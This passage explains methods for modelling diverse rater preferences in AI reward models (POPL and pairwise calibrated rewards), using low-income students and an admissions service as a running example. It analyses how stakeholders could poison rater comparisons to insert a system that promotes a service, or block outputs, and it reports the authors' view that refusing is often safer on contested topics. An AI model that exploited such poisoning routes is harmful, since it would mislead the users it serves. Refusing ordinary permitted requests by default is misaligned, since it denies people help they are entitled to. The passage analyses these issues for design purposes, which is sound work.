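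POPL doesn't need group labels during training, but someone must later choose a system for each user. In a small artificial test, the researchers made this choice using extra comparisons from each group, equal to 2% of the training data. A low-income student would similarly have to answer a few questions before the assistant could select a system that mentions the grant.

Lying at that stage mainly affects the liar's own assistant, but the training data are more vulnerable to manipulation. People with a stake in the admissions service could submit enough comparisons to add a system that recommends it to the set, and other users with similar answers might then receive that system. If the developer instead took a low percentile across the whole set, as in the jailbreak test, hostile raters would regain some of their power to block outputs.

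### Matching the split between raters

To build pairwise calibrated rewards, Halpern and colleagues also keep several reward models, but they weight them to match how raters split on each pair of responses. They train the first model on the share of raters who prefer each response. They train each later model on the part of those shares that the earlier models don't reproduce, and then readjust all the weights.

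On four datasets, they compared these sets of models with the best possible single reward model, which always sides with the majority. Even sets of two to four models matched the raters' split more closely than the single model did, and the improvement levelled off at about six. The models also ranked new responses differently from one another.

The method needs several ratings of each pair but no record of who gave them. Small panels often miss minorities. If four students judge each pair, 41% of panels will include no low-income student. Low-income students' views can still appear in the average over many pairs, but the developer cannot rely on the split in ratings for any one pair.

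Developers who remove extreme models must decide how much disagreement to allow. In Halpern and colleagues' theorem, a model counts as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random rater exceeds

$$b \times (\text{lowest possible rate}) + (b+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the average squared error in matching the raters' split, and *b* is a constant of at least 2. Suppose ε is 0.0001, *b* is 6 and the raters form two blocs that agree internally. A model that represents a bloc of 20% can never be an outlier, because it disagrees with a random rater only four times as often as the majority's model does. A model that represents a bloc of 2% becomes an outlier once the blocs disagree on more than about 8% of pairs. This safeguard therefore threatens very small groups more than the low-income students.

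Halpern and colleagues suggest that a system could show answers from all of the models, combine those answers into one statement, choose the model that best fits a user's stated preferences, or draw a model at random according to the weights. They think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested subjects.

The random draw removes the threshold that manipulators must cross under other rules. If only 5% of raters back the admissions service, an assistant that uses the average never recommends it, while one that uses the random draw recommends it in about 5% of relevant answers. Additional dishonest raters raise that share gradually, so even a small group has some influence, but it can't take over the system all at once. Choosing a model by each user's stated preferences would keep most of those recommendations away from students who don't want them, if the students reveal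 enough about themselves for the system to choose correctly.
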